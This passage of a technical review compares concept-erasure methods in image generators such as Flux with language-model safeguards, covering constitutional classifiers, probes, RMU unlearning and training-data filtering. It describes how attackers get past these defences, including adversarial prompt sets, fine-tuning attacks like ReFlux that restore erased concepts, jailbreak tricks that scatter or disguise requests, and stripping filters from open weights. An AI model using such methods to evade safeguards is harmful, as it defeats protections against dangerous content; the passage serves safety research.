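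VisualErase instead tries to remove the concept from the weights that form the image. For styles and celebrities, it edits self-attention as well as the cross-attention layers that ESD-x edits. Results for ESD-u show that training such layers is not enough if the loss covers only the concept's name. The task vector method avoids that limitation because it fine-tunes with an empty caption. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the task vector method kept recovery after ten steps to 6.1 percent, but its accuracy on unrelated concepts was about ten points lower than ESD-u's.

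## Flux: erasure in a model without separate cross-attention

ESD's two variants depend on a boundary between cross-attention and the rest of the denoiser. Black Forest Labs' Flux has no such boundary because it replaces the U-Net with a transformer in which text and image share attention layers. It also has a second text encoder. Most erasure methods for Stable Diffusion 1.4 therefore need changes to run on Flux, and the results depend heavily on how researchers make those changes.

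### How a prompt enters Flux

Flux has 12 billion parameters. Its denoiser predicts a velocity instead of noise. The velocity is the direction in which to move the latent along a nearly straight path from noise to picture.

Flux encodes a prompt with both CLIP and T5, a network that Google trained on text alone. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2026), a paper on attacks against erased models, explains that CLIP supplies a coarse summary of the prompt, which is combined with the timestep to form a modulation signal that adjusts the denoiser's activations. T5 supplies a vector for each token, and these vectors enter the denoiser alongside the image. T5's output has 256 positions of 4,096 numbers each, making it about 18 times as large as the CLIP output that Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses.

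The denoiser has 19 dual-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream blocks. In a dual-stream block, text and image tokens have separate weight matrices but take part in one joint attention step:

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\begin{bmatrix}Q_{\text{text}}\\ Q_{\text{image}}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}K_{\text{text}}\\ K_{\text{image}}\end{bmatrix}^{T}\right)$$

For a 512 × 512 picture, 256 text positions and 1,024 image patches give an attention matrix $A$ with 1,280 rows and columns. In the part with image rows and text columns, image patches attend to text, as in cross-attention. Text tokens also attend to the image, so their vectors change from block to block, whereas every cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion 1.4 receives the same conditioning vectors. A single-stream block also applies the same weights to text and image tokens.

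| Edit location in Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Nearest equivalent in Flux | What an edit there misses or affects |
|---|---|---|
| Word-embedding table | One table in each encoder | Changing one table leaves the other intact |
| Encoder layers | CLIP layers and T5 layers | A CLIP edit acts only through the modulation signal |
| Cross-attention projections | Text-side matrices in the dual-stream blocks | The single-stream blocks keep their old weights |
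| Rest of the denoiser | Image-side matrices, modulation and single-stream blocks | A single-stream edit changes text and image processing together |

The shared weights make erasure harder in practice. *Z-Erase* reports that earlier erasure methods typically cause image generation to collapse in models built entirely from single-stream blocks.

Closed-form edits are awkward for another reason. UCE needs a fixed input vector for each name, but after the first block of Flux, a text token's vector also depends on the image being generated. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* still reports good results on Flux with a different formula. UCE itself has given opposite results in two papers, which evidently applied different edits under that name. In *EraseAnything* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024), using UCE to erase nudity reduced detections on a standard prompt set from 605 to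 173, the lowest count in the comparison, but worsened FID from 21.32 to 30.71. In the HiRM paper, UCE left ordinary images intact but removed little of the concept.

### EraseAnything's choice of layers

Gao and colleagues first found that a word still has an identifiable place in joint attention. The columns of $A$ that belong to "soccer" show where the ball will appear, and setting those columns to zero removes it. However, slightly misspelling the word brought the concept back, as it did with Kumari and colleagues' embedding edit, because both methods depend on particular tokens.

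EraseAnything therefore trains weights instead of blocking tokens. It adds a LoRA to the text-side query and key matrices in the dual-stream blocks, which takes 3.57 megabytes per concept. It leaves out the value matrices, and *Erased, But Not Forgotten* gives a reason for this: training them proved numerically unstable. Training only the dual-stream blocks also avoids changing weights that text and image share, though Gao and colleagues don't give that as their reason.

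If keys and values play the same roles in Flux as in Stable Diffusion, EraseAnything mainly changes which tokens receive attention and leaves much of the content they carry unchanged. In Lu and colleagues' terms, it would then be closer to avoidance than to destruction.

Its erasure loss has two parts, which Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, write out as

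$$\lVert v_{\theta'}(c)-\left(v_\theta(c_\varnothing)-\eta\left[v_\theta(c)-v_\theta(c_\varnothing)\right]\right)\rVert_2^2+\gamma\sum_{j}A_{:,j}$$

The first part is ESD's loss with velocities $v$ in place of noise predictions. The original weights are $\theta$ and the edited ones are $\theta'$. The second part penalises attention to the target's tokens $j$, with strength $\gamma$. Early versions learned the positions of those tokens instead of their meaning, so the researchers shuffled the words of each training prompt. Flux handles shuffled prompts surprisingly well. In an example from *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, a shuffled prompt about a red car on a mountain highway still produced the car, the colour and the road.

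Two further losses protect other content. One keeps the model's predictions close to the original for concepts that should survive. The other compares the target word's attention pattern $F$ with the pattern $F_s$ of a synonym and the patterns $F_i$ of unrelated words, which a language model picks:

$$\log\frac{\sum_i\exp(F\cdot F_i/\tau)}{\exp(F\cdot F_s/\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between the words. Gao and colleagues want $F$ to move towards the unrelated words and away from the synonym. Minimising the formula as printed would do the reverse, so the paper presumably has the fraction upside down.

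EraseAnything handles synonyms better than some older methods do. Fan and colleagues erased ten everyday concepts, such as cars, shoes and dogs, and used CLIP to measure how strongly each still appeared. When prompts used the erased name, EraseAnything and UCE scored almost the same, at 12.5 and 12.4, where lower is better. When prompts used synonyms, EraseAnything scored 18.6 and UCE scored 27.5.

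### Six edits on the same adversarial prompts

The HiRM paper, *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, compares edits to different parts of Flux. It tests how well they erase nudity, using a ready-made set of adversarial prompts called Ring-16. HiRM-R and Diff-QuickFix replace only CLIP and leave T5 unchanged. For ESD and Ablating Concepts, the researchers trained the same matrices that EraseAnything does, so these three methods edit the same location with different training objectives. The last column shows the results of combining an edit with HiRM-R.

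| Method | Part edited | Attack success rate | With HiRM-R added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 88.42% | 37.89% |
| UCE | Denoiser | 65.26% | Not tested |
| Diff-QuickFix | CLIP encoder | 57.89% | Not tested |
| ESD | Text-side queries and keys | 41.05% | 12.63% |
| EraseAnything | Text-side queries and keys | 29.47% | 3.16% |
| Ablating Concepts | Text-side queries and keys | 11.58% | 3.16% |

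HiRM-R was not trained on Flux, but it more than halves the success rate there and keeps the CLIP Score on everyday captions at 0.308. Its lead over ESD is only three images, though, since the percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 95. ESD does better on Ring-77, a set of longer prompts, where the success rate is 32.63 percent with ESD and 44.21 percent with HiRM-R.

The three methods that train the same matrices have success rates ranging from 11.58 to 41.05 percent, so the objective makes a large difference here too. Ablating Concepts does best, but it has the lowest CLIP Score in the comparison, at 0.302. In the paper's sample pictures, all three methods often changed the background and composition, while HiRM-R mostly kept the original scene.

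Fan and colleagues also tested Flux edits on Ring-A-Bell prompts, the family that includes Ring-16, and the older methods ranked in almost the opposite order. Attack success rates were 11.01 percent for ESD-x, 22.93 percent for UCE and 27.50 percent for Ablating Concepts. EraseAnything's rate was nearly the same in both papers, at 29.36 and 29.47 percent. The two groups adapted the older methods separately and probably used different prompts and detector thresholds, so we can't tell from either table which method works best on Flux.

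### Does T5 carry the concept past the CLIP edit?

HiRM-R blocked every Ring-16 prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where CLIP is the only text encoder, but 37.89 percent of them still succeeded on Flux. The unedited T5 encoder in Flux probably passes the concept to the denoiser. This is an inference, because the HiRM paper doesn't edit T5 or test the two encoders separately.

The architecture makes the inference plausible, because T5's detailed token vectors bypass the edited CLIP encoder and can describe a scene much more fully than CLIP's summary can. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* reports that optimising CLIP embeddings in Flux has a negligible effect on the picture. Not every change to CLIP has so little effect, since HiRM-R's replacement encoder prevented more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Perhaps an incorrect CLIP summary can disrupt a concept that T5 describes,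 even though a correct summary can't produce the concept by itself.

But an edited encoder can lose much of its effect in a new model even when that model has no T5, as AdvUnlearn's did in DreamShaper. Some of HiRM-R's failures on Flux could have the same cause, because Flux's denoiser learned its own response to CLIP's output. The experiment in *TEA* also suggests that an unedited T5 doesn't explain every failure, since about a quarter of attacks on Flux still succeeded with both encoders edited. The prompts were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

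A direct test would give the full prompt to one encoder and the null text to the other, then swap the inputs. If the concept appeared about as often when CLIP received the null text as when CLIP was edited, the concept would probably be reaching the image through T5.

### Why two edits block more than one

With HiRM-R added to EraseAnything, 3 of 95 prompts still produce the concept, compared with 28 for EraseAnything alone and 36 for HiRM-R alone. Unedited Flux produced the concept for 84 of the prompts, so HiRM-R alone failed on 36 of 84, or 43 percent. If its failures were independent of EraseAnything's, it would also fail on about 43 percent of the remaining 28, which is 12. The same calculation predicts about 17 failures when HiRM-R is added to ESD and about 5 when it is added to Ablating Concepts, and the observed counts were 12 and 3. Those two differences are too small to mean much,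 but the one for EraseAnything is harder to dismiss.

One possible explanation is that the denoiser draws the concept only when the combined signal from the two encoders is strong enough. The denoiser edit weakens its response to T5's tokens, and HiRM-R disrupts CLIP's summary, which enters by a different route. A prompt might therefore still produce the concept after either change alone, but not after both. Nobody has measured the two signals separately, so this is also an inference.

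The combination doesn't improve every result. On 1,000 prompts from another attack, adding HiRM-R to Ablating Concepts raised the attack's success rate from 3.2 to 4.4 percent, a difference of 12 images that could be chance. Image quality on everyday captions hardly changed, since no CLIP Score moved by more than 0.001.

In a second experiment on Stable Diffusion, the researchers combined HiRM-S, trained to erase nudity, with SPEED, a U-Net edit that had erased 50 celebrities. Both erasures still worked, but recognition of the celebrities that the model was supposed to keep fell from 88.48 to 79.30 percent. Because the two edits had different targets, this experiment tests whether they can work together in one model, not whether a second edit blocks what the first one misses.

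All the Flux attacks in the HiRM paper use prompts prepared in advance. The researchers didn't fine-tune the combined models or search for new prompts against them, and they didn't try learned embeddings (vectors supplied directly in place of T5's output), recovered starting noise or partial images. Some of these routes bypass one of the edits entirely. For example, a user with the weights can put the stock CLIP encoder back, which takes the ESD combination from 12.63 back to 41.05 percent.

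A prompt search adapted to the edited model could also do much better than a fixed list of prompts. When Fan and colleagues used UnlearnDiffAtk on Flux, it succeeded 68.80 to 98.16 percent of the time against nine single edits. Those figures are probably too high, because *Erased, But Not Forgotten* found that this attack often produces distorted pictures on Flux that the nudity detector flags anyway. Even so, the 3.16 percent for the combined edits applies only to attackers who don't adapt their prompts.

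### Fine-tuning before and after an erasure

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so in principle it can undo an edit anywhere in the model. Li and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can also do this by accident. In U-Net models such as Stable Diffusion, erased concepts have returned after researchers fine-tuned the edited model on a small or seemingly unrelated set of pictures.

*Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection*, a CVPR 2026 Findings paper, reports that Flux was more stable. Fine-tuning Flux models on different data did not reliably bring back erased concepts, either with the paper's own erasure method or with the others it tested. The researchers moved these results to the supplement because they considered the attack much less effective on Flux.

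The only figures are for ARCE, the researchers' own method, which leaves Flux's weights unchanged. ARCE adds an extra key and value to each attention layer. Training adjusts the key to draw attention away from the erased word, and the value supplies a neutral replacement, such as "fish" for tench or "hammer" for chain saw. For the fine-tuning test, the researchers trained these additions on the original Flux and attached them to versions already fine-tuned on celebrities, cartoon characters or objects such as garbage trucks. Over ten concepts, the erased concept scored 0.194 on the fine-tuned models and 0.20 on the original, so the erasure worked about equally well on both.

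In the ARCE test, fine-tuning came before the erasure and never changed the added keys and values, whereas in the U-Net experiments it came after the erasure and could overwrite it. The ARCE result shows that the method works on modified versions of Flux, which is useful for a developer who supports many of them, but it doesn't show that an erasure survives later training. The broader claim about Flux depends on the results for the other methods, for which the paper gives no figures.

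Erasure holds up much less well against deliberate fine-tuning. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* introduces ReFlux, an attack that trains an erased model to produce the concept again. It restored concepts in two versions of Flux and in Stable Diffusion 3. In one example, Ablating Concepts had removed Picasso's style from Stable Diffusion 3, and the attack brought back his bold outlines and fractured shapes while keeping the layout of each scene. ConceptPrune, which erases a concept by removing neurons, resisted the attack best in the paper's nudity test but still failed in some cases.

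Fan and colleagues ran the ReFlux attack against seven edits on Flux, and it succeeded between 85.32 and 99.08 percent of the time. The rate was 88.99 percent against EraseAnything and 86.24 percent against their own improved version. They say the improved version has the lowest attack success rate on every benchmark, but their table shows a slightly lower rate for MACE under ReFlux and a much lower one for ESD-x on Ring-A-Bell.

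Flux could still be stable under unrelated fine-tuning despite these findings, because ReFlux directly targets the erased concept. Like other fine-tuning tests, ReFlux may also reteach the concept. To compare Flux fairly with the U-Net models, researchers would have to erase a concept from Flux's own weights, fine-tune those weights on unrelated pictures, and test for the concept before and after fine-tuning.

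## Input filters and weight changes in language models

Tests on image models repeatedly lack the same control, a realistic model trained without the erased concept. Researchers have built that control for large language models, which write text one token at a time, and have compared it with models edited after training. Commercial language models also use input filters daily, so researchers can use language models to check which findings about the location of erasure also hold for a different kind of network.

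A language model looks up a vector for each token of the prompt, as CLIP does. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which outputs a new set of vectors, called activations. The last layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

| Image generator | Language model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
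| Edit to the text encoder | Classifier that screens requests | The classifier is a separate model and can also read the answer |
| Edit to the denoiser | Unlearning in the weights | The edited layers also process the prompt |
| Learned embedding | Optimised soft prompt | The vectors enter the same layers that write the answer |
| Model that never saw the concept | Model trained on filtered data | The image version exists only for small models of handwritten digits |

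### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, screens requests with classifiers. It trains them on synthetic examples generated using a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. The first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic reports that this version increased computation by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percent. In a public contest to break it, participants found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field.

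This design was weak because neither classifier compared the question with the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could scatter a request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it meant little without the question. Such tricks also make the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one trick and 49 percent under another. Misspelling names in image prompts can involve a similar trade-off.

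The newer design uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. To save computation, a much simpler classifier screens everything beforehand. This is a linear probe, which takes the activations $\psi_t$ from all layers of the guarded model at token $t$ and computes

$$p_t=\sigma(a^T\psi_t+b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability of harm. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

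Training the probe is awkward because each label covers a whole conversation, while the probe has to judge every token as it appears. A harmful conversation often opens harmlessly, and an ordinary loss would teach the probe to distrust such openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the raw score over 16 tokens, giving $\bar z_t$, and weight each token's loss by

$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

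Here $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores. Tokens that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can give a harmless opening a low score. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight, which makes sense because one alarm is enough to stop the answer.

When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues tested this version alongside earlier ones. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

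| System | Computing cost, relative to the oldest design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

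The clearest result is that the newest design in the table adds less computation than the oldest. If the oldest added about as much as the published first version, the newest would add less than 1 percent to the computation needed to run the model.

The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up between three and four vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between tests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported for the first version, but their own rebuild of that design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent, so the new architecture accounts for little of the difference.

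No one found a universal jailbreak for the newest system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. The contest for the two-stage version without a probe had also produced none, but experts outside the contest later found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a bypass is found therefore depends on who is searching and for how long, as it does with image models.

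The probe doesn't fully belong on the text side of the analogy, because it reads the guarded model's own activations. It is more like PURE, the image edit that Moon and colleagues built from cross-attention activations. The probe's predictions also agreed less with the larger classifier's than two separate classifiers' predictions agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the larger classifier blocked more attacks than either did alone, probably because each caught some that the other missed.

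### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a broader set of classifiers, which cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. This resembles an edit to an image generator that redirects a painter's name to "painting", since the user gets a less capable substitute instead of nothing.

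Anthropic says the classifiers trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable to the 0.05 percent in the table, because a session can contain many requests and these classifiers cover far more subjects. At launch, most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company expected such fallbacks to decline as testing continued. On a later help page, Anthropic describes the same arrangement for Fable 5.1 and still tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity.

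An external contest with more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. An outside partner also tried single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief testing. Anthropic accepts that preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that they can be detected before anyone uses them widely.

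Anthropic also offers Fable 5's underlying model to selected organisations as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* points out that Fable 5 without its safeguards has the same hacking abilities as Mythos. The filter therefore leaves the model's knowledge intact. Pham and colleagues suspected a weaker version of this in erased image models. Keeping that knowledge can be an advantage for a hosted service, because the developer can give trusted users the full model without training a second one.

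### Filters on hosted and downloaded models

Users of Fable 5 can't remove its classifiers, because the classifiers run on computers that Anthropic or its partners control. Anthropic can also improve them after release. It keeps traffic from its strongest models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that only become visible across many requests.

These safeguards don't work once users have the weights, and the developer can't recall the copies. A filter shipped with an open-weight model is a separate program, so a user can run the model without it. Even a probe, which reads the model's activations, is a small extra calculation that the user can skip. Users can likewise replace an image generator's edited text encoder with the public original. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) call the freedom to modify an open model "the defining challenge" for its safety.

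Hosting a model doesn't rule out every change to its weights, because some services let customers fine-tune models and weights can leak. A developer who relies on a filter still has reason to ask what the model would do without one.

### How RMU unlearns

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a language model's weights. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it along with a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. The questions serve as a proxy for measuring more dangerous knowledge, and the benchmark excludes questions that experts considered sensitive.

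RMU uses a set of texts to forget, $D_f$, and a set of ordinary texts to retain, $D_r$. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the original model's activation at token $t$ in one chosen layer, and $h_{\theta'}(t)$ the edited model's. RMU minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_{\theta'}(t)-c\,u\rVert_2^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_{\theta'}(t)-h_\theta(t)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

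where $|x|$ is the number of tokens in a text, $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and $c$ sets the length of the new activation. The first term pushes the activations for forbidden material towards one meaningless vector. The second keeps the activations for other text where they were, with a strength set by $\alpha$.

An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Further experiments showed that the direction hardly mattered and that the method worked by increasing the magnitude of the activations, which later layers struggle to process. For retained text, the researchers used Wikipedia articles instead of general biology papers, because the model could relearn the forbidden subject from text too close to it.

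RMU's loss has the same form as HiRM's, which pushes the text encoder's output for an erased concept towards a random direction. RMU also resembles HiRM in where it edits the model. It updates only the chosen layer and the two before it, usually early in the stack. Unlearning is therefore only partly comparable to a denoiser edit. Users can't detach the edited layers, but most of the network that generates the answer is unchanged.

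By the usual measure, RMU works well. On the biology questions, where guessing scores 25 percent, it lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7 to 31.2 percent, and that of the larger Yi-34B from 75.3 to 30.7 percent. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge dropped by only one or two points. The damage was mostly to neighbouring subjects, much as erasing Van Gogh harms Monet, with large losses in introductory virology and computer security. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes such methods for disturbing activations regardless of the features they carry.

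Early tests suggested that the knowledge was hard to recover. Linear probes trained on the edited model's activations answered the questions only slightly better than chance. A prompt search that jailbroke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps still produced gibberish from the edited model after 2,500, though the researchers tried only one question from each of two subjects. But when they fine-tuned an RMU-edited model on the cybersecurity texts it was supposed to forget, its score recovered. *The WMDP Benchmark* therefore recommends RMU for hosted models and says that it doesn't prevent relearning in open ones.

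### Sixteen steps of fine-tuning

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested RMU and seven other unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They used five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with activations or weights. For some of the methods, the table gives accuracy on the biology questions under the strongest attack of each kind. The last column gives a score for conversation quality.

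| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, fine-tunes a model so that its activations for forbidden text are at right angles to their original direction. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) is another fine-tuning method. Before any attack, both reduce accuracy to about the level of guessing. Under prompt attacks, accuracy stays close to that level with representation rerouting but rises to 38 percent with ELM. Both methods fail badly under tampering. TAR, which trains a model to resist tampering, withstands it much better, but the resulting model can barely hold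 a conversation. The image edits that best resist learned embeddings do similar damage to the image generator.

Every fine-tuning attack took at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, one step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. A model can't plausibly learn the answers to a benchmark of more than 1,200 questions from so little training, so most of the recovered knowledge was probably still in the weights.

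When O'Brien and colleagues used ordinary Wikipedia articles to fine-tune models protected by circuit breaking, the protection quickly failed. Since the articles weren't about the forbidden subject, the fine-tuning must mostly have undone the suppression rather than retaught the subject. In similar tests on image models, it is harder to rule out that the new pictures supplied something useful.

Defences against tampering had not improved much by early 2026. *TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, it tried a range of training settings, as a determined attacker would. Current defences that developers add during safety training largely failed.

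### Soft prompts and the missing encoder

A soft prompt replaces or alters the word embeddings at the model's input with vectors found by optimisation, so it is the direct counterpart of textual inversion. Che and colleagues included such an attack in their tampering tests. They optimised each perturbation on 64 biology questions and required it to work on other questions too, so it couldn't succeed merely by encoding the answers. Textual inversion, which learns from pictures of the target, lacks this safeguard.

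Across 65 unlearned models, the embedding attack's success correlated with that of the prompt attacks, but the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65. The embedding attack was one of the six whose best result appears in the table's tampering column, so it can't have raised RMU's accuracy above 57 percent. Soft prompts are a threat to unlearned language models, but these results don't suggest that they are as dominant as learned embeddings were against some edited image models.

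The structure of the two systems may explain part of the difference. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the encoder turns the prompt into conditioning vectors once, and then a separate network draws the picture from them. A language model has no such handover. Each token passes through the same layers whether the user wrote it or the model did. Write the model as

$$y=G(F(v))$$

where $v$ is the sequence of input vectors, $F$ is the stack up to and including RMU's edited layers, and $G$ is everything above them. RMU changes $F$ to $F'$. A soft prompt changes $v$, so it still has to pass through $F'$. To skip the edit, a user has to insert activations directly into $G$, which corresponds to giving a denoiser conditioning vectors from elsewhere.

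Evaluators do run such tests. For example, O'Brien and colleagues optimise changes to the activations at five depths of their models. But this route is less convenient than with an image generator, because each new token that a language model writes is fed back in and passes through the edited layers, so a single set of borrowed vectors isn't enough for a whole answer.

Language models also have no separate text encoder that users could replace with a public copy, as users of Stable Diffusion can with CLIP. This makes no practical difference if the complete unedited model is public, as Llama 3 is, because users can download that instead.

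### Training without the knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* provides the missing control. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full collection and others on the same collection with documents about potentially dangerous biology removed.

The filter first keeps every document that contains fewer than two of 6,178 technical terms. A small trained classifier then selects which of the other documents to remove. The strict version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more of the terms, which came to 8.42 percent of documents in the main training phase and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase. Even the full two-stage filter added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

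A model can score 46 percent on the benchmark by always choosing the longest answer, so its score can overstate what it has learned. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other models answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
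|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Strict filter, then two-stage filter in the final phase | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, so someone who tested only with ordinary prompts might have preferred it.

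The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the removed kind of text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't raise their biology scores. Fine-tuning restores knowledge quickly in an edited model, whereas a model that never had the knowledge learns it slowly, if at all. Quick recovery is therefore good evidence that an edit left the knowledge in place.

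The models are small and weak, which limits how far the result extends. The unfiltered model got fewer than half of the multiple-choice questions right, and a more capable model might fill gaps by reasoning from related biology. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They think good training text may be harder to obtain than computing time, since the WMDP data and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

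Filtering the training data takes little extra compute only if the developer does it before training. One of these training runs took about five days on 128 high-end processors, so a developer who notices a problem afterwards has the same reason as an image-model developer to edit the model instead of retraining it.

### When the user supplies what the model lacks

Filtering information out of a model's training data gives little protection when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was included. Adding circuit breaking prevented this because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject itself. No combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

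A language model can repeat a fact from its prompt even if it never learned that fact. This supports the doubt about null-text attacks on image models, which also supply the content they are meant to recover.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for general tendencies such as rudeness. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other projects that removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. They suggest that precise technical knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a general tendency can emerge without any particular document. If the same is true of images, filtering should work better for a specific object, such as a cassette player, than for an art style, whose colours and brushwork appear in many other paintings. No one has tested this with a full-sized image model.
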